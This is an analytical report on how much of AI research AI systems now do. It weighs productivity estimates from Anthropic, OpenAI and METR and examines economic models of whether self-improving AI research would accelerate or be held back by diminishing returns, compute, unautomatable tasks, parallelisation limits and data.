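People still make most of the larger decisions. Anthropic analysed sessions with its coding agent, many of them unrelated to AI research, and found that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only about 20% of the decisions about how to do it. One reason may be that models still make the larger decisions badly, as they did when they designed useless evaluations for METR.

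The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers, in interviews for the November report, criticised the agents' judgment and what they called "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed. But they said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce important insights for the main training run of its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

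AI researchers use "research taste" to mean the ability to tell which problems and ideas are worth pursuing. One objection to all the evidence so far is that taste is the part of research that matters. An AI without it could be an excellent assistant but still be unable to advance AI research by itself.

Anthropic replies that most AI progress comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and rarely from sudden insight. It says Claude is already good at this kind of work. If choosing the direction is only a single-digit percentage of the work, people who hand over the rest to AI can direct far more research. This is plausible, but Anthropic doesn't say how it arrived at the percentage, and the time a decision takes is a poor guide to its importance, since a team can choose a hopeless project in an afternoon and then work on it for a year.

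Wen and colleagues suggest that agents could make up for poor taste by trying more ideas. A simple idea may beat one that sounds elegant, so testing both may be better than having a good sense of which will win. Trying many ideas worked in their study because each training run took less than two hours. No company can test a hundred ideas in full three-month training runs. It can test them on small models first, but Wen and colleagues warn that ideas that work on small models may fail on large ones. Taste therefore seems to matter most when experiments are expensive, as they are at the frontier.

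Anthropic also replies that taste may be just another ability that models lack for a while and then acquire, as happened with explaining jokes. The next-step test and Codex's contribution to GPT-6.2 Astra both offer some support for this. The objection describes AI research in 2026 well, but it gives little reason to expect that people will still be choosing the problems in five years.

### How much of the whole job AI does

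OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried to summarise in a single number how much AI research AI can do. OpenAI estimates that in October 2026, working without human intervention, its agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

These are tasks that researchers chose to give to agents, so they leave out work that nobody thought an agent could do. EconoTimes notes OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed what they delegate. The success rate would rise even if the agents stayed the same if researchers learned to hand over only suitable tasks, and it would understate the agents' improvement if researchers became more ambitious.

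In its September report, OpenAI found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months needed at least one human intervention. An agent that needs a correction after three hours may still save most of a day's work, but someone has to notice that it has gone wrong.

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, Anthropic proposes tracking how much of its AI R&D is done by AI. It estimates that Claude led 26% of this work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised. Anthropic tries to count all of its AI R&D, including work that people choose to do themselves.

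The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes how Anthropic measured AI's contribution to its work. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its work records, internal messages and other documents from July, and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude investigated how people carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed. A separate copy of Claude then rated each kind of task on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. More than 90% of the work was at least a collaboration between people and AI, but none was fully autonomous.

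The categories are weighted by the human working time they represent, so many trivial tasks can't push the number up. But Claude did much of the rating, and it might misjudge its own contribution. The jump from 1% to 26% may also exaggerate how suddenly Claude improved. If Claude was already doing nearly half of many tasks in February, a modest improvement could have moved all of them into the "led" category at about the same time.

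### More code, finished tasks and faster progress

Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code as in 2024, its researchers estimated that AI had made them about four times as productive, and its models were improving about twice as fast as before. These figures come from different months of 2026, and they could all be correct because they measure different things.

Code output is the number of lines written, whether or not anyone needed them. Task success, such as OpenAI's 46%, measures whether an agent did what someone asked, but the finished task may have had little value. Felt productivity is people's own estimate of how much more they get done. Faster AI progress means better models arrive sooner, which also depends on how many experiments the company's chips can run and whether those experiments are worth running. A researcher who writes code in an hour instead of a week may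 still wait several days for an experiment's result.

The fourfold estimate is the median answer from a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams. They compared what they produced with Claude Mythos Preview to what they would have produced without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* is more sceptical, partly because people may use AI for low-value work they wouldn't otherwise have done. Its author would expect very capable AI much sooner if the estimate were right.

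A survey of 101 OpenAI researchers suggests a smaller gain. The median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the best coding agents. If 60% of a team with the agents would produce as much as the full team without them, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. This estimate could be too low, because people may be reluctant to give up colleagues even hypothetically.

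METR (2026) also surveyed people about how much AI had increased the value of their work. They estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and expected this to reach 2.5 times by March 2027. METR staff gave lower answers than any other group. METR thinks this may be because its staff knew of earlier findings that people overestimate how much AI helps them.

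In a 2025 METR trial, sixteen experienced open-source programmers worked on real tasks and were randomly allowed or forbidden to use AI on each one. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster.

That result is now out of date, because the programmers used AI tools from early 2025. In August 2025, METR began a second trial with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. The new programmers took about 4% less time with AI, with a plausible range from 15% less to 9% more. However, METR (2026) concluded that the benefit could be much larger among the people and tasks missing from the trial. Programmers who rely on AI may not want to join a study that sometimes forbids it, and recruiting them gets harder as AI becomes more useful. Those who do join may hold back the tasks for which AI helps most. METR thinks AI probably did speed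 up open-source programmers by late 2025, but it can't say by how much.

To measure progress in AI directly, which none of these studies does, METR sent staff to work inside Anthropic for eleven weeks in the autumn of 2026. They interviewed employees and examined private data on the company's models, computing power and use of AI. They relied mainly on an index that combines many benchmark scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4.

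Anthropic itself had been more cautious in public, saying in an August report that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) says that a private version of the report put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure was plausibly higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research.

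METR's assessment was not a controlled experiment, and the estimate applies to well-specified tasks, the kind AI is best at. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Outsiders therefore can't check much of the reasoning, which makes it hard to evaluate METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. If the guess is right, and the effects of the different causes add together, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI, instead of 1.9.

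## Whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder

A speed-up like the one METR estimated at Anthropic could compound or fade. Each round of research produces a better AI to help with the next, but it also uses up some of the easier ideas. Premise 3 holds only if the extra help outweighs the extra difficulty.

In 2013, Yudkowsky framed this as a question about returns on cognitive reinvestment. As with the neutrons in Turing's atomic pile, the process dies out if each gain leads to less than one further gain of the same size, and grows if it leads to more. Yudkowsky complained that hardly anyone had worked this out formally for Good's argument, and proposed that people on each side write down the returns they expected and the possibilities they thought history had already ruled out.

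In Bostrom's equation, a self-improving machine's intelligence grows exponentially if recalcitrance, the effort needed for each further unit of intelligence, stays constant. If recalcitrance doubles whenever intelligence does, the machine gains the same amount of intelligence every month. But nobody can measure recalcitrance without a unit of intelligence, so most recent work uses algorithmic efficiency, *A*, which researchers can at least estimate.

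### The condition for acceleration

The usual starting point is a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Applied to AI, it is

rate of change in *A* = *δ* × *L*^*λ* × *A*^(1 − *β*)

where *L* is the amount of research labour and *δ* is a constant.

The exponent *λ* reflects duplicated effort. If *λ* is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Economists usually assume a lower value, because some extra researchers will try the same ideas as their colleagues. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 0.75 as a conservative value for technology in general, which means a hundred times the effort speeds up research about thirtyfold. It suggests that *λ* could be closer to 1 for AI researchers, because each additional copy is as able as the first.

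The exponent *β* reflects how quickly ideas get harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by *A*:

growth rate of *A* = *δ* × *L*^*λ* / *A*^*β*

If *β* is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays the same, the growth rate falls by about 29% every time *A* doubles.

Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, the number of AI researchers grows in step with efficiency, so *L* is proportional to *A*. Putting this into the equation gives

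growth rate of *A* = constant × *A*^(*λ* − *β*)

The growth rate therefore rises with *A* if *λ* is greater than *β*. Because *r* equals *λ*/*β*, the dividing line for *r* is 1.

The step from *A* to *L* is most reliable when *A* measures how efficiently an AI uses compute when it runs. If *A* measures how efficiently compute is used in training, a higher *A* gives the company a more capable AI instead of more copies. Chan and colleagues then have to assume that a model trained with twice the effective compute is worth twice as many researchers, an assumption they call potentially questionable.

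When research effort grows just fast enough to offset the growing difficulty, progress is steady and *A* doubles *λ*/*β* times for each doubling of effort. Researchers can therefore estimate *r* from the growth rates of *A* and effort, without knowing *λ* or *β*.

Ord defines *r* differently from this report, as 1 + *λ* − *β*. The threshold is still 1, but if *λ* is 0.6 and *β* is 0.5, for example, *r* is 1.2 in the notation used here and 1.1 in Ord's.

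### An example with numbers

Suppose the first doubling of *A* after full automation takes four months. According to the equation, each later doubling takes 2^(*β* − *λ*) times as long as the one before. If *β* is 0.5 and *λ* is 0.6, each doubling takes about 7% less time than the last, so the second takes 3.7 months and the eleventh takes two months. If *λ* is 0.4 instead, each takes about 7% more time, and the eleventh takes eight months.

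The table shows how long ten doublings would take, which is roughly a thousandfold increase in *A*.

| *λ* | *β* | *r* | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.8 | 7% longer | 56 months |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.0 | the same | 40 months |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.2 | 7% shorter | 30 months |
| 0.30 | 0.25 | 1.2 | 3% shorter | 34 months |
| 0.96 | 0.80 | 1.2 | 10% shorter | 26 months |

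The last three rows have the same *r* but different speeds. The exponent *λ* − *β* equals *β*(*r* − 1), so *r* determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, and *β* affects how sharply it does so.

Even in the first row, where the gains fade, *A* rises a thousandfold in under five years. An *r* slightly below 1 rules out self-sustaining acceleration, but progress can still be very fast for several years if it starts fast.

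Chan and colleagues do a similar calculation with values averaged from three fields of AI research, 1.40 for *λ* and 1.01 for *β*. With these values, each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. With an initial doubling time of four and a half months, progress is ten times as fast after about a year and a half, provided *r* stays the same and nothing else slows it.

That result could be wrong even if *r* is right. A *λ* of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace, which is hard to believe. The researchers who produced these values call such exponents unrealistic and hope that the ratio is still about right. But the speed depends on the difference between *λ* and *β*, not their ratio. If both were half as large, *r* would be unchanged, but a tenfold speed-up would take about 32 months instead of 17.

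### Estimates of *r*

Ideas get harder to find in almost every field that economists have examined. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, 2020) provides the best-known evidence, from industries ranging from agriculture to computer hardware. According to Chan and colleagues' summary of the findings, sustaining the same rate of progress took substantially more research labour in field after field.

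People sometimes take this as evidence that an intelligence explosion is impossible, but it shows only that *β* is above 0. Computer chips are a good example. The eighteenfold fall in research productivity that Thorstad cites means that companies needed about eighteen times the research effort to keep up the pace, which is roughly four doublings. Over the same period, from 1971 to 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, or 21 times in all. That gives an *r* of about 5. Ideas became much harder to find, yet each doubling of effort bought five doublings of output. This didn't cause an explosion because a doubling of transistors didn't double the number of chip designers. (The 5 is also somewhat generous for this purpose, because Bloom and colleagues measured effort in money, which pays for equipment as well as people.)

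For software, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a 2024 study by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho as the most detailed so far. They found that the returns might be high enough for growth to accelerate, but the evidence was inconclusive. They estimated the returns for computer chess at 0.83. Chess has unusually good data because ratings show how much programs improved each year, while most fields of AI have only an average rate of progress over a long period.

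Estimates for fields closer to today's AI are mostly higher. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) gives central values between 1.2 and 1.9 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. The 90% range for reinforcement learning is 0.38 to 2.71, which is too wide to support a firm conclusion. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* uses a central value of 1.2, and an earlier Forethought report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson gave a range of 1 to 4. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects these estimates, and the table shows those with a central value.

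| Field | Source | Central *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Computer vision | Forethought | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |

Three of the four ranges include 1. The exception is the language-model estimate, which is also the most relevant.

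### Why the estimates are fragile

To estimate *r* for language models, Ho and Whitfill needed to know how fast research effort had grown. They counted published papers on natural language processing, assuming that more productive researchers publish more, and got an estimate of 1.89.

They also measured research input another way, using OpenAI's staff and computing power from 2022 to 2025. Staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and spending on compute about 3.7-fold. They estimated that compute made up two thirds of research input, so total input doubled about 1.7 times a year. Algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, which is about 1.6 doublings. Dividing 1.6 by 1.7 gives an *r* just below 1. Two reasonable measures of effort in the same field therefore put *r* on opposite sides of the threshold.

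Both measures leave out research done elsewhere. For example, language models use residual connections, a feature of network design that owes a lot to work in computer vision. OpenAI also borrows ideas from universities, where staff and computing power have probably grown more slowly than at AI companies. If researchers could include that work, their estimate of the growth in total effort would be lower, and *r* would be higher.

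The measure of progress may be an even bigger problem. According to Cunningham and colleagues, estimates of yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency include threefold, 3.5-fold and tenfold. If research effort triples every year, these give an *r* of 1, 1.1 and 2.1. Chan and colleagues use a doubling time of four and a half months, which is a little over sixfold a year and gives an *r* of 1.7.

The estimates of *r* may also be too high. Companies increased their computing power enormously during the years these data cover, and some software improvements help much only at large scale. The Transformer, for instance, is much better than older network designs when there is a lot of training compute, but only slightly better when there is little. Chan and colleagues point out that some of the apparent software progress may therefore have depended on growing compute, and would not continue with a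 fixed stock of chips. Experiments also need compute. Under one simple assumption about how much they need, Ho and Whitfill would divide all their estimates by three, which puts them all below 1.

Most estimates, however, cover only the main training run, so they miss gains from further training and better scaffolds. They also treat a smarter AI as equivalent to some number of extra researchers, which probably understates its value if some problems need a genius.

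Even a precise estimate of *r* would describe only the past. Jones designed his model for economies that grow by a few percent a year. If the number of researchers rose a thousandfold overnight, his model would predict implausibly fast progress right away, even though experiments would still take time to run.

The evidence doesn't establish whether diminishing returns would prevent acceleration after full automation. A central guess slightly above the threshold of 1 seems reasonable before accounting for compute for experiments, but the uncertainty is much larger than the distance between that guess and 1.

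### More researchers and better researchers

Tadepalli objects to treating research labour as a single quantity because this implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's own model separates progress in *capability*, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in *efficiency*, how much of that work it can do with a given amount of compute.

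In the model, AI's efficiency and the range of tasks it can do must both improve fast enough. If AI becomes more efficient but never learns new tasks, the company soon has a vast amount of AI labour for some tasks but has to wait for people to finish the rest. If AI learns more and more tasks but becomes no more efficient, the company has to spread the same computing power over more tasks, so its AI workforce doesn't grow.

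Much the same condition applies to efficiency. Tadepalli combines four estimates to find that efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year, while staff at leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold. This gives an *r* of 1.07, with a 95% range from 0.45 to 2.52. Unlike most earlier estimates, this one relies mainly on the cost of running models, which determines how many AI researchers a company can run.

For capability, he uses METR's time horizons. If a model can do every task up to a certain length, a longer horizon leaves people fewer tasks. From the lengths of METR's tasks, he calculates that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the remaining human work. The returns come to 3.45, far above the threshold of 1, though the range of 0.60 to 8.22 again extends below 1. The 60% figure is shaky because it depends on only 15 tasks longer than four hours. When he includes tasks of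 one to four hours, it falls to about 30%, which would lower the returns to roughly 1.4, still above the threshold.

Tadepalli then ran the calculation 200,000 times with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges. Both conditions held in 49% of the runs. He warns against reading this as the probability of an intelligence explosion, since the ranges only reflect how much published estimates disagree, and the model leaves out compute for experiments. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the runs. Both conditions held in 85% of the fifth of runs with the fastest growth in efficiency, and in none of the fifth with the slowest.

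### Whether the loop is strong enough yet

The condition that *r* must be above 1 assumes that AI does all the research. In 2026 people still do much of it, so the loop is weaker. Cunningham and colleagues work out a condition for self-sustaining acceleration that also applies to partial automation. Three numbers, multiplied together, must exceed 1:

return to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of algorithmic efficiency on AI capability > 1

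The return to research is *r*, and research effort now includes compute as well as labour. The measure of capability is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. One point is a modest step, about the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had both been roughly tripling each year. The last number, about 6.5, comes from the relationship between training compute and benchmark scores, so a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index.

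The middle number is the hardest to estimate. If the other two are 1 and 6.5, it has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional point on the index must make AI research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research as a whole that much more productive.

For a rough estimate of the actual effect, Cunningham and colleagues go back to February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. At that time there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff have since estimated that AI makes them four times as productive. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% per point, since 1.09 multiplied by itself 16 times is about 4. The product is then

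1 × 0.09 × 6.5 ≈ 0.59

A 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency therefore leads, through better AI and more productive research, to a further gain of only 0.59%, which leads to another 0.35%, and so on. The loop adds to progress, but each round contributes less than the one before. To reach 15% per point over the same period, AI would have had to make research more than nine times as productive.

The 9% figure is probably too high for the period as a whole. It relies on the fourfold estimate, which even Anthropic says overstates the gain and which covers only staff productivity. A twofold gain would work out to about 4% per point.

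But the threshold may also be too high. It depends on a return to research of 1, based on a 2024 estimate of algorithmic progress. If efficiency has been doubling every four and a half months while inputs still triple each year, the return is about 1.7 and the product is 0.98, almost exactly at the threshold. It is therefore reasonable to conclude from the poor data available that the loop is too weak, but changing one estimate could overturn that conclusion.

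### Whether the loop is getting stronger

Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect of each additional point to grow. GPT-2 was a big improvement on GPT-1, but neither was useful to AI researchers, while the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 made a large difference to their work. An average over 16 points can therefore understate the effect of recent points. For example, if productivity rose fourfold over all 16 points but only 30% over the first eight, each of the last eight would have raised it by about 15%.

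In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown a hundredfold in six months. This is some evidence that the models help with research, since a company is unlikely to give up that much compute unless it believes they do. But the starting share may have been tiny, and the growth indicates how much OpenAI values the help without measuring how much it speeds up research.

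Other evidence suggests that AI agents may run out of improvements they can find. METR asked AI agents to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress almost stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. People kept finding improvements, at around $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. If AI research in general is like this, AI will quickly use up the easy ideas and leave the harder ones to people, and spending more on agents won't help much.

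AI might also speed up only part of the work. Suppose training a model involves two steps, each of which uses half the compute, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if AI eliminated all the compute used by that step, training would still need half as much compute as before. And a step that already uses a chip at 50% of its maximum speed can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which the condition holds for a while and then fails. They also think that, at first, progress is more likely to accelerate in easily checked skills such as programming and mathematics than in all AI abilities.

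AI companies already have much of the information needed to determine how strong the self-improvement loop is. Cunningham and colleagues would most like to know how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside the companies, how they divide their research spending between people, data, experiments and running AI, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. A company could also measure how much a newer model helps its researchers by randomly giving some of them the newer model and others an older one, then comparing how much they achieve. Tadepalli calculates that knowing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency would remove 45% of the uncertainty in his result, while knowing all five of his other inputs would remove only 24%.

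### Fast progress is not the same as self-amplifying progress

It is tempting to look for the threshold in the pace of progress itself. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, explains why that could be misleading. His model has a "recursive reproduction number", similar to the number of people each patient infects in an epidemic:

reproduction number = (gain × share that gets through) / hardening

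The gain is how much a small improvement in AI's research ability could raise research productivity. Only part of the gain reaches the next system, because some is lost, for instance when reviewers can't keep up with the code that AI writes. Hardening is how quickly further progress becomes more difficult. Improvements compound if the part of the gain that reaches the next system, divided by the hardening, is above 1, and shrink if it is below 1.

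The total amount of research doesn't appear in this formula. A company that doubles its staff and computing power makes faster progress, but it also reaches the harder problems sooner, so the reproduction number stays the same. Progress can therefore be very fast while the number is below 1. It can also be slow at first when the number is just above 1, because small gains take many rounds to build up. METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before is compatible with a number above or below 1. A number above 1 can also fall as the remaining problems get harder, unless someone finds a new approach.

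Burtsev doesn't estimate the number for real companies, and his scenarios are illustrations, not forecasts. But his model raises the possibility that improvements could build on each other across companies in a way that measurements at a single company would miss. Suppose an improvement at either of two companies leads to further gains of 0.7 times its size there and, through published papers, shared software and staff who change jobs, 0.5 times its size at the other. Each company's own loop stays below 1, but across both companies each round of improvements is 1.2 times as large as the one before.

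## What else could hold the process back

Besides researchers, AI research needs chips to test ideas, data to train on, and time for one step to finish before the next can begin. The calculations about diminishing returns mostly assume that a larger AI workforce gets proportionately more research done. Premise 4 holds only if none of these other inputs becomes so scarce that the extra AI researchers have little to do.

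### Compute for experiments

Suppose AI does all the research at a company with a fixed stock of chips, and the number of AI researchers grows a millionfold. Each researcher then has a millionth as much compute for experiments. If they can make up for this by choosing experiments more carefully and learning more from each result, labour and compute are what economists call substitutes. But if every idea needs a large test, however much thought went into it, labour and compute are complements, and most of the new researchers will be waiting for chips.

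The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily one input can replace the other. With equal weights on the two inputs, the usual formula is

research effort = (½ × compute^((*σ* − 1)/*σ*) + ½ × labour^((*σ* − 1)/*σ*))^(*σ*/(*σ* − 1))

When compute and labour are both 1, research effort is also 1. If labour then grows a millionfold while compute stays fixed, the effect depends on *σ*. If *σ* is 0.5, research effort only doubles, and even infinite labour would not raise it further. If *σ* is 2, it rises about 250,000-fold. At the dividing line, where *σ* is 1, the formula takes a different form and research effort rises a thousandfold.

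Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that if *σ* is below 1, AI progress on a fixed stock of chips can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve. They consider that fairly implausible, since a constant number of human researchers would then be enough to cause an explosion.

To estimate *σ*, they gathered data on staff, wages, compute and chip rental prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek for various years between 2014 and 2024. Compute became far cheaper relative to researchers over this period. If companies responded by using much more compute per researcher, that suggests the two are substitutes. They estimated *σ* at 2.58, well above 1.

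Whitfill and Wu then tried counting experiments instead of raw compute. They assumed that a useful experiment has to be close in size to the company's largest training runs, so that

number of experiments = research compute / compute used for frontier training

Although chips got cheaper, frontier training runs grew so quickly that the price of running one rose faster than wages. Companies nevertheless spent a growing share of their money on compute. This time *σ* came out at −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A *σ* of zero would mean that no amount of extra thinking can replace a missing experiment.

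So the same data support opposite conclusions, depending on whether useful experiments must grow along with frontier models. If a test at a thousandth of the size is informative enough, a company can run a thousand times as many tests. However, a fixed thousandfold advantage doesn't change the outcome in the model. To change it, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small experiments, and that more research could plausibly improve this. But an idea that Anthropic's automated researchers had developed on small models made no clear difference when applied to Claude Sonnet 4.

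The data are also too poor to settle much. Whitfill and Wu had one news report on how OpenAI divided its compute in 2024, so they assumed that research compute was a third of training compute at every company in every year. This implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, although that number is one of the two inputs in their second calculation. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for OpenAI in 2024, with 90% of R&D compute going to experiments and 10% to final training runs. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute another way, the more optimistic estimate of *σ* fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the dividing line.

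### Algorithms that work best with more compute

Fixed compute might also limit the gains from better algorithms. According to one well-known estimate, algorithmic progress made training language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to work out which inventions were responsible.

The researchers began with a small modern Transformer, undid one improvement at a time, and measured how much more compute the model needed to do equally well. Most of the improvements had saved less than half the compute. All of them together, including the switch from the LSTM (an older network design) to the Transformer, made training about eight times as efficient. Even with published estimates for improvements the researchers hadn't tested, the total gain was under a hundredfold.

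Most of the missing progress seems to depend on scale. When Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of various sizes, the LSTMs needed about 8 times as much compute to reach a low standard of performance and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extending this trend to the training runs of 2023, they estimated that even an early Transformer would have been 352 times as efficient as an LSTM. Balancing model size better against the amount of training text also helped more at large scale, where it increased efficiency by another factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88% of the 3,360-fold improvement they could reconstruct.

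The Transformer dates from 2017, but its advantage over the LSTM kept growing for years because companies kept training larger models. With a fixed stock of chips, gains of this kind would stop. It could also be harder to discover the next idea of this importance, because it might look unremarkable in a small test.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case:

AI ability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

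Here *T* is training compute. Better algorithms raise ability as long as *A* is below *T*. Once *A* reaches *T*, they have no effect until the company gets more chips.

They reply that companies may have found algorithms suited to large scale because they were expanding and so had good reason to look for them. A company that couldn't expand would look for ways to make better use of the chips it had, as university researchers already do. It would also still have an enormous number of chips, so it could discover things that only work at that scale. The 352-fold figure is a long extrapolation, because the largest Transformer in the experiments had only 29 million weights. The study also leaves out everything after 2023, including most of the progress in reinforcement learning. It gives a good reason to expect slower algorithmic progress on fixed compute than the historical record suggests, but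 it can't show how much slower.

### Tasks that AI can't do

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI learns to do 90 days' worth of the work instantly. The other ten days remain, so the project is ten times as fast and no faster. In general,

maximum speed-up = 1 / (share of the work AI can't do)

*The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, a sceptical post written when GPT-4 was a leading model, similarly compared automating 90% of AI research to having ten times the staff. Its author expected a shortage of chips and training data to make even that less useful than it sounds.

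But the share of work that AI can't do may keep shrinking. The limit on the speedup rises to twentyfold when that share is 5%, and to a hundredfold at 1%. By Tadepalli's rough estimate, each doubling of the time horizon lets AI do 60% of the work still left to humans. Starting from 10%, three doublings would leave 0.64% and raise the limit to about 156-fold. If horizons double every four months, that would take a year. With fixed chips it would take a little over two years, because Tadepalli attributes only 46% of the growth in horizons to better software.

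The tenfold limit also assumes that every project needs all its tasks in fixed proportions. In practice, more work on one task can sometimes make up for less on another. For instance, if AI tests a program very thoroughly, people can spend less time reviewing it. Tadepalli's model allows for this, and the limit becomes

maximum increase in research = (share of the work AI can't do)^(−1/(1 − *σ*))

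where *σ* now measures how easily one task can replace another. If *σ* is 0, the limit is tenfold again when people do the last 10%. With Tadepalli's central value of 0.61, it is about 370-fold, though only unlimited AI labour would get research that far. The 0.61 comes from a model of the whole economy, and AI research could be quite different.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that we have no data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they would slow everything else. People may also keep doing some tasks that AI could do, because of regulation or because companies are slow to change how they work.

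### Work that can't be done all at once

Even a fully automated company would have to do some things one after another. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers, with today's tools, could double its productivity in the next ten minutes. They would have to find possible improvements, make them and test them, probably several times over. Yet the usual growth models imply that enough engineers could do it, because in those models each doubling of the workforce speeds up progress by the same proportion, without limit.

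Trammell suggests instead that there is a limit to how many researchers can usefully work at once. Better tools raise this limit. For example, a good simulator lets engineers test many changes to the factory in parallel, and software that coordinates AI agents lets more of them work on one project.

AI research has such a ceiling for at least two reasons. Many computations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones, so extra chips allow more experiments but don't necessarily finish any of them sooner. Researchers also have to avoid repeating each other's work, which is difficult when they are copies of an AI with the same habits of thought. Trammell suspects that Einstein and Bohr together advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred copies of Einstein would have.

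The effect of this ceiling depends on how fast it rises. If it rises as fast as the AI workforce grows, it makes no difference. If it rises more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than the technology improves, an explosion still happens, but more slowly. If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may make progress permanently faster without making it accelerate indefinitely.

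Hardly anyone has studied which of these is closest to the truth. Trammell expects the ceiling to rise sharply when AI replaces human researchers, since AI researchers can share code and experiment logs without years of training. Developers may also learn to make the copies think differently from each other. And AI researchers could become more intelligent, which would speed up research without adding more of them. To measure the ceiling, Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as making NanoGPT train faster, for the same length of time and seeing when additional agents stop helping.

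### Data, and fields where feedback is slow

According to Chan and colleagues, internet data is on track to grow too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress after 2028. Expert demonstrations may not fill the gap, because people could struggle to produce useful examples for an AI that is better than they are.

In mathematics and programming, developers get around this with reinforcement learning, since a computer can check each answer within seconds or minutes. Much of AI research allows similarly quick checks. An agent can change some training code, run it and see whether the model learns faster. Biology is much harder to learn this way. A model might propose a thousand drugs in an afternoon, but someone has to make and test them on cells, then on animals and people, and the results can be ambiguous even after years.

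Researchers disagree about how serious a data shortage would be. Cunningham and colleagues cite one argument that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data, and another that most of it lets models learn more from the same data, which would make a shortage less serious. They think better filtering of internet text gives a one-time gain. Data for later training looks easier to expand, because AI could help design new practice problems and ways to check the answers.

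### Narrow acceleration and growth spurts

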